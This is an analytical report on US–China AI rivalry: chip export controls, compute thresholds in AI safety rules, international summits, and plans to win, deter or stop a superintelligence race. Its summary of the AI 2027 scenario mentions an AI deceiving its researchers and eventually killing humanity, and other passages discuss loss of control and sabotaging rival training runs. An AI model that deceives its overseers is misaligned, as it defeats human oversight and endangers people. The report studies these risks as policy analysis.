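The H20's performance fell much further below the H100's than the H800's did. A company would need nearly seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic speed of one H100, so even if each H20 cost half as much, the same arithmetic would cost more than three times as much. But the H20 had fast memory, which the 2023 limits did not restrict. Memory often matters more than arithmetic when a trained model is answering users, so the H20 held back training more than everyday use.

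The bureau had also learned that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. It expected to approve sales to most buyers in those other countries.

### Allied controls and the December 2024 rule

American controls on chipmaking machines depended on allies because Dutch and Japanese firms make many of the best ones. In March 2023 the Dutch government said it would require licences for some deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which are less advanced than ASML's top models. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) set the starting date at 1 September and cited national security. Japan introduced licences for 23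 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023.

The Dutch government extended its export controls to more chipmaking machines in September 2024, according to *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024). The Jordan Times reported that these were two ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, and that ASML called the change technical and expected no effect on its finances. US rules already restricted some sales of both models, so the change largely moved decisions about those sales from the US government to the Dutch government.

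In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the Bureau of Industry and Security called the earlier controls effective but found that Chinese chipmakers were still buying foreign machines that depended on American technology. It added two more foreign direct product rules, one for certain advanced machines bound for China and the other for a wider range of equipment for listed Chinese companies. The bureau advised sellers to assume that any such machine containing even one chip might fall under the rules, since almost every chip factory uses American tools.

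Countries that could impose their own controls, including the Netherlands and Japan, were largely exempt. This gave other governments a reason to adopt similar controls, because their companies would then answer to them instead of to Washington. It is hard to tell how much the allies were motivated by their own fears of China and how much by American pressure. Dutch ministers gave security reasons in both years, but they would probably have done so whatever their motive.

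The December 2024 rule also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory stacks that moved more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack that moved 800 gigabytes a second and covered 110 square millimetres, for example, would reach 7.3. The bureau noted that every stack then in production exceeded the limit. Chinese AI chips relied on imported high-bandwidth memory, so the bureau expected a ban to slow China's efforts to make its own chips.

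The limit on high-bandwidth memory applied only to memory sold separately. Memory already packaged with a processor fell under the older limits on chips instead. China could therefore still import Nvidia's H20s containing high-bandwidth memory but couldn't import the same memory for Huawei's chips. The rule did more to protect Nvidia from Chinese competitors than to reduce the computing power China could buy from Nvidia, though that may not have been its purpose.

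Officials also changed the definition of advanced DRAM. The 2022 definition used the spacing of a chip's features, but manufacturers could store more data in the same area without reducing that spacing, by redesigning the memory cells or stacking them. The new definition used cell size and storage density instead. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) lists 24 types of equipment and three types of software that were newly controlled, and 140 organisations that were added to the restricted list.

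In justifying the controls, the bureau still stressed military uses, but by then it also warned that large AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. Safety rules written in the same period addressed this risk and also used compute thresholds, though these were usually based on the total computation used to train a model.

### Compute prices and the safety tax

Export controls raise the price of computing power for one side, while chip subsidies can lower it for the other. The earlier race models took each competitor's capability as given. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) instead models developers as buying computing power and deciding how to use it.

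Each developer spends some of its computing power, Xp, on performance and the rest, Xs, on safety. The results are

performance: p = B × Xp^β

safety: s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while α and β measure how quickly results improve with extra computing power. The number θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, and so sets the size of the "safety tax", the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. At θ = 2, doubling performance cuts s to a quarter unless the developer spends more on safety.

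The value s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a prize if nobody causes a disaster, and everyone suffers if somebody does.

If two developers are identical, a rise in the price of computing power for both makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and each developer starts with s = 4. The chance that neither causes a disaster is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. If a price rise leads both to buy a quarter as much computing power for each purpose, they do less safety work, which halves s, but they also build weaker systems, which are easier to make safe.

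At θ = 2, the second effect multiplies s by 4, so s rises overall to 8 and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 79%. At θ = 0.5, it multiplies s by only 1.4, so s falls overall to 2.8 and the chance falls to 55%. Expensive computing power therefore raises the chance of avoiding disaster if powerful systems are much harder to make safe, and lowers it otherwise.

Jensen and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment as one hint that the tax might be low. Language models trained to be harmless improved with size about as fast as models trained only to be helpful. But the models were early chatbots, and the result may not hold for systems that can act on their own.

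A subsidy for one developer improves its chance of winning, but the effect on safety depends on the subsidy's size. If the subsidy is enormous, the rival can barely compete, so the favoured developer can spend freely on safety and the risk of disaster approaches zero. A small subsidy can raise the risk, because the favoured developer may use it to build a more powerful system while still under pressure from its rival.

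The effect of a subsidy also depends on who receives it. In one example, a developer is twice as productive as its rival and the subsidy halves the price of computing power. If the safety tax is moderately high, it is best to subsidise only the stronger developer, because a wider lead lets it do more safety work. If the tax is very high, it is best to subsidise neither. If the tax is low, subsidising the stronger developer can be worse than subsidising the weaker one, because the weaker one neglects safety as it falls behind and may cause a disaster.

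Subsidising the more careful developer is not always wise. It reliably helps if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy. If the two developers' attitudes differ only slightly, the subsidy can backfire by putting more pressure on the less careful one. Helping the less careful developer can then be safer, because the careful one won't give up as much safety to catch up.

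Like a subsidy for the leader, an export control widens the gap between leader and follower, but it does so by raising the follower's costs. By the model's logic, it is more likely to improve safety when the safety tax is high, because the leader then has less reason to rush and the follower builds weaker systems that are easier to control. When the tax is low, the control may mainly leave the follower with less money for safety work. Controls introduced to slow Chinese military AI could therefore make an accident either more or less likely.

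The model is only a rough guide to policy. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer for many sets of parameter values but didn't prove them. Developers in the model can't leave the race, so it can't represent an embargo that drives one out. These developers also care only about winning. If they valued more capable AI for its own sake, even a huge subsidy might not make them act safely.

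### The case for the controls and the early objections

The argument for the controls was that advanced chips would improve China's weapons and that China couldn't replace the chips soon. Critics challenged both claims in public comments, which the Bureau of Industry and Security answered in October 2023. One critic cited research showing that Chinese military systems mostly used older chips made in China. The bureau agreed that some systems did, but replied that supercomputers and the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, needed better ones. Neither side showed how many advanced chips the Chinese military would use. If it would use only a few, it could get them through smuggling, and the controls would mostly affect civilian AI.

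The evidence that the controls restricted access to the best chips is stronger. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times, which later policy changes could reduce to 3.54 times. This figure compares single chips, so it measures how much performance a Chinese developer lost on each legal purchase. It doesn't measure how far Chinese AI fell behind, since it leaves out smuggling, rented computing power and the option of buying more of the weaker chips.

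Early on, one commenter feared that lost sales would weaken the lead the controls were supposed to protect, because American firms often spent their Chinese revenue on research. This was plausible in 2022, but Nvidia's data-centre revenue then rose from about $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to about $115 billion two years later, as demand for AI elsewhere more than made up for any losses. Nvidia might have earned still more without the controls, and smaller suppliers benefited less from the boom, but a shortage of money clearly didn't stop American chip development.

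Stockpiling proved a more serious problem. Companies had asked for more time to prepare for new rules, and the bureau answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on equipment. The Dutch controls provide a rough test, because they took effect nearly six months after they were announced. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. A large amount of equipment therefore reached China while the controls were taking shape, but the figures don't prove a rush to beat the deadline, because ASML said it was filling older orders, many of them for less advanced chips. Chinese AI companies had a similar opportunity to stockpile during the year in which Nvidia could sell A800s and H800s.

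Critics also predicted that the controls would push China towards its own chips. One claimed in the comments that Chinese suppliers of chipmaking materials had already benefited significantly. The bureau admitted that local firms might fill the gaps, but it had tried to choose "key gateway items" that China needed and couldn't make.

By December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security had reported that China was responding to the controls by funding chip research, new factories and domestic toolmakers. This supports the critics, but Chinese leaders had wanted an independent chip industry for decades, so some of the spending would have happened anyway. The controls probably had more effect on Chinese buyers, who now had a reason to choose a worse local product over a foreign one that might become illegal. Even so, Epoch AI's low estimate of Huawei's output in 2026 suggests that China was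 slow to replace foreign chips.

Another critic warned that the United States would alienate its allies if it acted alone. The Dutch and Japanese controls are evidence against this, although both came months after the American rule and left gaps that the US government was still trying to close in late 2024.

A commenter had warned the US Bureau of Industry and Security that China might retaliate with its own trade restrictions, and the bureau had replied that such concerns could not deter it from protecting national security. China did so after the December 2024 rule. It banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricted graphite, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024). Gallium and germanium are used to make chips.

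## The first frontier safety rules and summits, 2023 to 2024

The United States, China and the European Union wrote their first rules for the most capable AI models while the United States was tightening its chip controls. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had made the subject urgent for all three. They also began to discuss AI risks with one another.

| | China's interim measures | US executive order | EU AI Act |
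|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In force August 2023 | Signed October 2023 | In force August 2024 |
| Trigger for the strictest duties | A public service that could sway opinion | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^25 training operations, or a decision by the European Commission |
| Main duties | Pass a security assessment and register the algorithm | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents |

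### China's interim measures

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published strict draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. Three months later, it and six other agencies issued a softer final version. Sun and Zeng compare the two in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. Under the draft, companies had to ensure that their training data was accurate, had three months to stop a model from repeating illegal content, and faced fines of up to 100,000 yuan for serious violations. The final version calls for "effective measures" to improve the data and drops the deadline and the fines. It also exempts organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public.

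Parts of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) clearly reflect rivalry. The measures encourage independent innovation in chips and algorithms, give equal weight to development and security, and let officials block foreign services that break Chinese rules.

Rivalry's role in the softening is less clear. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that American chip controls intensified the technology contest and so reduced Beijing's incentive to regulate strictly. But the controls were already six months old when the regulator published its strict draft, so they can't explain the change alone. Between April and July, companies such as Baidu and SenseTime gave feedback on the draft, and the ministries for science and industry joined the regulator in issuing the rules. The economy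 was also weakening, with youth unemployment passing 20%, and Zhang counts the slump as a cause too. Zhang quotes a Chinese legal scholar who wrote that "the failure to develop AI is the biggest threat to our national security". Rivalry may have helped the ministries that favoured growth win the argument.

*A Red Flag* (Abiri and Huang, 2023) takes almost the opposite view, that China chose to slow generative AI, mainly for internal political reasons. The duty to uphold "core socialist values" supports the claim of a political motive. But Sun and Zeng note that eleven companies had reportedly won approval for public services within three weeks of the rules taking effect, so the rules don't seem to have slowed companies much.

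### The US executive order

President Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) required companies to report their training plans for powerful models and the results of safety tests, including tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They also had to report how they protected a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could copy to run the model. They didn't need permission to train or release a model.

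The reporting duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters.

The order dealt with foreign rivals most directly in its section on cloud computing. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that trained a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The chip controls had left a gap, because a Chinese company that couldn't import H100s could still rent them through the cloud. The section didn't name China, and elsewhere the order promised to promote safety principles with other nations, "including our competitors".

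Security fears made this regulation easier to adopt, since a president could not have used a defence law for an ordinary consumer rule. But a president can cancel an order without Congress, and Donald Trump rescinded this one on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, mainly to regulate risky uses such as software that screens job applicants. After ChatGPT's release, legislators added rules for the models themselves. Under the Act's *Article 51*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, officials presume that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. GPT-4's training probably took about twice that many, still well below the American threshold.

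Fear of falling behind nearly removed these duties. In November 2023, Italy, France and Germany called for rules that would let European companies compete in "the global race of AI" (*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, 2023). They opposed a stricter tier for the most powerful models and instead wanted developers to follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first. Fortune (2023) traced the French and German position to two local companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. A co-founder close to President Emmanuel Macron handled Mistral's lobbying.

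The deal negotiators reached in December kept the stricter tier. Macron complained afterwards that Europe was "very far from the Chinese and the Americans" and might end up regulating things it no longer made, according to Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says* (2023). He also worried about Britain, which had no such law. European governments were therefore afraid of losing business to allies as well as to China. In an interview excerpted by Slashdot, Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, answered that clear rules would help innovation by making the market predictable. Both were guessing, because no company had yet had to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) later delayed some of the Act's other duties.

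The Act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The record points mostly to reasons other than great-power rivalry. The Act's *Recital 24* bases the exemption on the EU treaties, which leave national security to member states. Governments had agreed on it in November 2022, before ChatGPT was released, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported at the time. Minutes obtained for *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) show that France's representative insisted on keeping the exclusion "at all costs". Much of that dispute was about police and border surveillance, which has little to do with China. The exemption still leaves military AI, where a security dilemma is most likely, outside the Act.

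### Why regulators counted operations

Dangerous abilities are hard to define and usually can't be tested until a model exists. Computing power is much easier to measure. Developers must also plan for it in advance, so they know early whether a model will cross the threshold (EU AI Act, Recital 112).

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) trace both the safety thresholds and the chip controls to research which found that language models improved predictably as developers increased computing power, data and model size. Ben Buchanan, a scholar who later advised Biden on AI, argued that computing power gave the United States a more usable advantage than AI's other two main inputs, data and algorithms, because chip supply is so concentrated. This shared origin may explain why the two kinds of rule resemble each other.

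They measure different things, though. The chip controls limit how fast a single chip can work, while the safety thresholds count the total operations in a training run. Suppose a developer has 30,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is about 40% of an H100's peak speed, a realistic share because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The time needed to reach the American threshold is

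30,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second

10^26 / (1.2 × 10^19) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days.

A training run reaches the European threshold in less than ten days. On 30,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips for China, a run would take about 640 days to reach the American threshold at the same share of peak speed. The chip controls therefore slow a training run of this size but don't prevent it.

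The order also required companies to report computing clusters, but only those with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A company could therefore have to report a model without having to report the cluster it was trained on.

### Is compute a good proxy for danger?

Gupta and Reddie argue that a compute threshold is a poor way to identify military AI. Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. Researchers have also found a Chinese-origin dataset for training software to spot radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Such systems are plainly military, but no compute threshold would identify them.

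Better methods also weaken a fixed threshold. If they cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 in 2026, below both thresholds. By February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) had warned that efficiency gains and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, were undermining the European threshold.

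Gupta and Reddie's other objection is that Washington never precisely defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so officials could move the thresholds whenever commercial priorities changed. They propose defining weaponisation by intent and demonstrated ability, and testing for it with regularly updated benchmarks.

The AI Act's drafters anticipated part of this criticism. A recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations" of what a model can do, and the threshold as an initial figure that should change with the technology. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. The American order applied the same idea more crudely, by setting a lower threshold for biological models.

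This is a good argument for a threshold that decides which models deserve a closer look. Regulators can add a missed model later, and the developer of a harmless one just has to do some paperwork. The argument is weaker for the chip controls, where exceeding the limit usually means losing the sale. The Ukrainian example also counts mainly against the chip controls, since the AI Act doesn't cover military systems.

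### California's SB 1047

The same arguments came up in California, where state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. The state could have sued them over disasters such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

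Opponents warned that the bill would help China. OpenAI wrote that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California, and that AI should be regulated federally instead because it is important to American competitiveness and national security. Investors and open-source developers feared that legal risk would discourage American companies from publishing their models, and that Chinese models would replace them.

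Supporters also cited the threat from rivals. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence, backed the bill because its security rules would make it harder for adversaries to steal a powerful model. This is a strong reply to concerns about rivals, since a country loses its lead at once if its model is stolen, whereas a safety plan might delay it by weeks. It doesn't answer the worry about open models, which anyone can download.

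A broader argument for regulation had drawn on the chip controls. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding wrote in Foreign Affairs in June 2023 that China's language models were behind and their developers faced chip restrictions, so the United States could regulate without giving up its lead. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?* likewise argued that the United States could stay ahead of China without sacrificing effective governance. On this view, restricting a rival's chips lets a country pass safety laws at home with less risk of falling behind, as long as its lead lasts.

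The legislature passed SB 1047 in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Much like Gupta and Reddie, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a "false sense of security". China was prominent in the campaign against the bill but not in the official case for the veto. Newsom did mention that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so competitiveness probably mattered to him as well.

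### From Bletchley to Geneva

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China despite objections from some British politicians. China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, who told the meeting that all countries had an equal right to develop and use AI. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It promised cooperation but created no binding duties. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies to work together on testing new models.

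At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks and set limits on the risks they would accept. The Chinese government didn't sign the ministers' statement.

The United States tightened its chip controls on 17 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. A day later, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for developing countries to have a larger say. Zhang suggests that China wanted to rally support against the American restrictions. That may well be true, but the timing is weak evidence for it, because Xi spoke at a forum that China had planned long before the new controls, and the audience included leaders from the countries the initiative was meant to attract.

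Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023 and agreed that their officials should discuss AI risks. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said that American officials had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese government's account, *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (gov.cn, 2024), was also polite, but said that Chinese officials had objected to American "restrictions and repression" in AI. It also named the UN as the main channel for global rules. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported "very limited consensus" and no material outcome. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

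### Did the chip controls get in the way?

US technology restrictions clearly took up part of the conversation. China wanted to discuss them, but US officials had told reporters beforehand that American technology policy was not up for negotiation. An analysis from RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, described the dispute as one of several things that could derail later talks.

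Despite the controls, China came to the Bletchley summit two weeks after the October 2023 revision and agreed to the Geneva talks a month after it. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the South China Morning Post (2024) that even if the United States wouldn't cooperate on developing AI, China hoped to gain insight and influence by attending, and to look like a responsible power. The two countries also backed each other's UN resolutions in 2024, an American one on safe AI in March and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop AI in July.

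Arms sales to Taiwan had a much more visible effect on diplomacy than chip controls did. In July 2024, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control, citing those sales. It announced no similar suspension of the AI dialogue over chips. The controls may still have made Chinese officials less willing to share anything useful, but public statements aren't enough to establish this, and the underlying distrust might have had the same effect without the controls.

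The most specific agreement of the period came on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this policy in 2022, so the statement required little new from it, but China had not previously made the commitment jointly with Washington. The agreement included no means of verification. It also did not prevent either side from using AI to detect an attack or recommend a response, so the person making the final decision could still be relying on an AI system's assessment of what was happening.

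## Plans to win, deter or stop a race to superintelligence, 2024 to 2025

In 2024 and 2025, some analysts were planning for superintelligence, which they thought might matter as much as nuclear weapons. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to build it first. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expected states to deter one another by threatening sabotage. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argued that the United States and China should agree not to build it.

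All of them took seriously the idea that superintelligence could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other state. Their plans differed on speed, regulation and chips:

| Plan | Development speed | Regulation | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | Stay far ahead of China, slowing only at critical moments | Strict security at AI companies now, safety rules for other countries after victory | Keep export controls and build the largest data centres in the United States |
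| Deter | Keep improving AI, but make no bid for dominance | Mandatory safety tests and legal liability for developers | Track advanced chips, stop smuggling and build chip factories outside Taiwan |
| Stop | Halt only projects aimed at superintelligence | A treaty with verification | Monitor large data centres, perhaps with checks built into chips |

### The case for winning

Aschenbrenner released his book-length essay on 4 June 2024. Lawfare reported that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on its thesis, so he had a financial interest in the argument. It has four premises:

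1. The first country with superintelligence could defeat any other, even a nuclear power.
2. China can compete to build it.
3. An authoritarian government that had it could make its rule permanent and impose its will abroad.
4. No treaty would hold, because a country could gain too much by breaking it.

Aschenbrenner supported the first premise with the example of the 1991 Gulf War. A coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He expected billions of automated researchers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive.

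Aschenbrenner's case that China could compete has held up only in part. He estimated that a Huawei chip cost only two to three times as much as an Nvidia chip for the same performance, and noted that in a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. But China has struggled to make enough chips at any price, as Epoch AI's low estimate of Huawei's output shows. One reason, which Aschenbrenner did notice, is that Chinese AI chips still used Western high-bandwidth memory. The United States restricted that memory six months later.

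The fourth premise relies on a contrast with the Cold War. In the 1980s, arms control left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a secret programme to build a few more would have changed little. If a lead of a few months in AI could be decisive, a country that cheated on an agreement would gain far more.

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It proposed giving AI and data-centre companies long-term government contracts and top priority for supplies. According to Katzke and Futerman, proposals like this had not yet changed policy much, and the US government still mainly wanted a general technological lead over China.

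In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a racing government avoids rules that slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitor's. Racing could therefore explain both weak regulation at home and chip controls against a rival.

### Can a lead buy time for safety?

Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States slow down at some point to "cash in" part of its lead, perhaps by pausing for six months or giving safety research much more computing power. A country two years ahead would still lead by 18 months after a six-month pause, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind.

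The plan assumes that the leader would choose to use its lead this way, and OpenAI's record gives reason to doubt that. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note reports that OpenAI broke a promise to give 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which it set up to control future superintelligence and disbanded in 2024. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on that team, wrote that the best Chinese models at the time matched only second-tier American ones, so fear of China can't easily explain the broken promise. OpenAI was also competing with other American companies, and a national lead doesn't protect a company from domestic rivals.

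Theft could also erase a lead, although China would still need chips to run many copies of a stolen model. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted much tighter security at AI companies within one to two years. Soviet spies infiltrated even the Manhattan Project, despite its heavy secrecy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 works, reports Toby Ord's conclusion that even wartime security would leave rivals close behind and little time for last-minute safety work.

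Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States offer China a deal once American victory was certain. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept limits on dangerous technology. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before the United States won. They also doubt that Washington would prioritize safety, and warn that an American monopoly could lead to dictatorship in the United States.

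Beijing would have another reason to refuse, since a country with a decisive advantage could break its promise without punishment. *Demonstrating Restraint* explores some technical safeguards against this. American AI weapons could be designed to work only inside agreed areas, or to lose power automatically if credible evidence showed that the United States had broken its word. The United States might secretly train new systems without these limits, so China would need a way to detect them. Aschenbrenner's deal would therefore need much the same verification as the treaties he dismissed as "fanciful".

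### *AI 2027*

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that the scenario predicts a race but does not endorse one.

In the scenario, export controls and weak government support leave China with about 12% of the world's AI computing power. The Chinese government concentrates its new chips at one enormous site and brings its leading researchers together. China still lags, so its spies steal the weights of a leading American model, which narrows the gap to months. When researchers find signs that a newer American AI is deceiving them, a committee must decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the committee decides against slowing down, largely for fear of China, and AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, the US government concentrates American chips at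 the leading company, which uses its larger lead to build a safer system.

In this scenario, chip controls slow Chinese development, which lengthens the American lead, but they also give China a stronger motive to steal, which could wipe out the lead. The scenario shows how these effects might combine, but not how likely they are. If it depended on four steps, each with a 60% chance of happening given the ones before it, all four would happen only about 13% of the time.

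When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo already thought 2028 a better central estimate for AGI than 2027, and by late 2025 he had moved it to around 2030. That revision came before the faster progress of 2026, and it did not change the scenario's links between chips, theft and caution. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rendall and colleagues list among proposals for international limits on advanced AI.

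### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They coined the term Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

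They argue that a country that sees its rival trying to build superintelligence has a reason to disable the project before it is finished. If the rival succeeds, it could dominate everyone, and if it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. A state that expects its project to be disabled has less reason to begin.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of possible attacks, each more severe than the last. A government could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, and threats against other targets would come last. Burying a data centre might protect it from missiles, but building it would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still damage it.

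Aschenbrenner feared that spying would destroy the American lead, while Hendrycks and his co-authors think it helps each side see what the other is building. They would protect AI models from terrorists but not try to secure them against the most capable states. They argue that such security would take years and drive away foreign talent, since Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies.

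*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium, mainly to keep them from terrorists and small hostile states. Chips could estimate from signal delays which country they were in, and stop working if smuggled. The paper also proposes encouraging China to guard its own chips. It recommends building chip factories in Western countries, because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could turn the American advantage in computing power into a Chinese one.

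*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) rejects a Manhattan Project for AI because rivals would see it and try to stop it. The paper pictures a single compound in the desert, which satellites could easily spot. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted to support many existing companies with contracts, and these would be harder to attack than one compound. But rivals might find a large set of company projects just as alarming, so the objection still has some force.

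A threat of secret hacking is much more believable than a threat of a missile strike, but hacking might only delay a project whose owner has backups. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless computing, though they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But the United States never attacked, and China tested a bomb in 1964, which suggests that states may hold back even when they fear what a rival is building.

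Knowing when to act is also hard. Unlike a missile launch, which is a clear event, the start of a bid for dominance can look much like a training run for a commercial model. If AI research becomes fully automated and the leader needs three months to turn that into a decisive advantage, a rival that takes two months to notice and two more to prepare an attack will be too late. A rival that attacks at the first suspicion may cause a crisis over an ordinary commercial model.

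Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend inspections and clear communication to reduce such mistakes, and eventually a slow, jointly supervised project. They criticise pause treaties for lacking verification, but inspections would also be important for keeping their own standoff stable. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that deterrence also requires restraint, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling's point that a threat works only if the target believes it will be safe if it complies. A government that expected sabotage even if it complied would have less reason to stop.

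### The case for stopping

Katzke and Futerman accept the main premises of the case for racing to superintelligence but argue that they make racing a mistake. If superintelligence could defeat every army, rivals might start a war to stop a country from building it. The technology would also have to improve extremely quickly for one country to stay ahead of every competitor, which would leave little time to learn to control it. If its developers did control it, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions as well as its enemies.

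They see only three ways for an American project to avoid a serious risk of war. The first is that China doesn't understand what superintelligence could do, in which case the United States would have no race to win. The second is that the project stays secret, though its data centres and energy use would probably reveal it. The third is that China expects to win, which would mean the race was too close for either side to spare time for safety.

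The case for racing usually treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever its rival does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if its rival does too. The table compares the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to represent the racing view with Katzke and Futerman's:

| Result for one country | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
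|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, the expected payoff in the trust dilemma is 10p for holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, for racing. A country should therefore hold back if p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even poor verification might be enough to make holding back the better choice.

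These numbers are only illustrative, and others give less encouraging results. If racing alone were worth 2.5 in the first column instead of 4, the situation would become a trust dilemma, but a country would have to be at least 80% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

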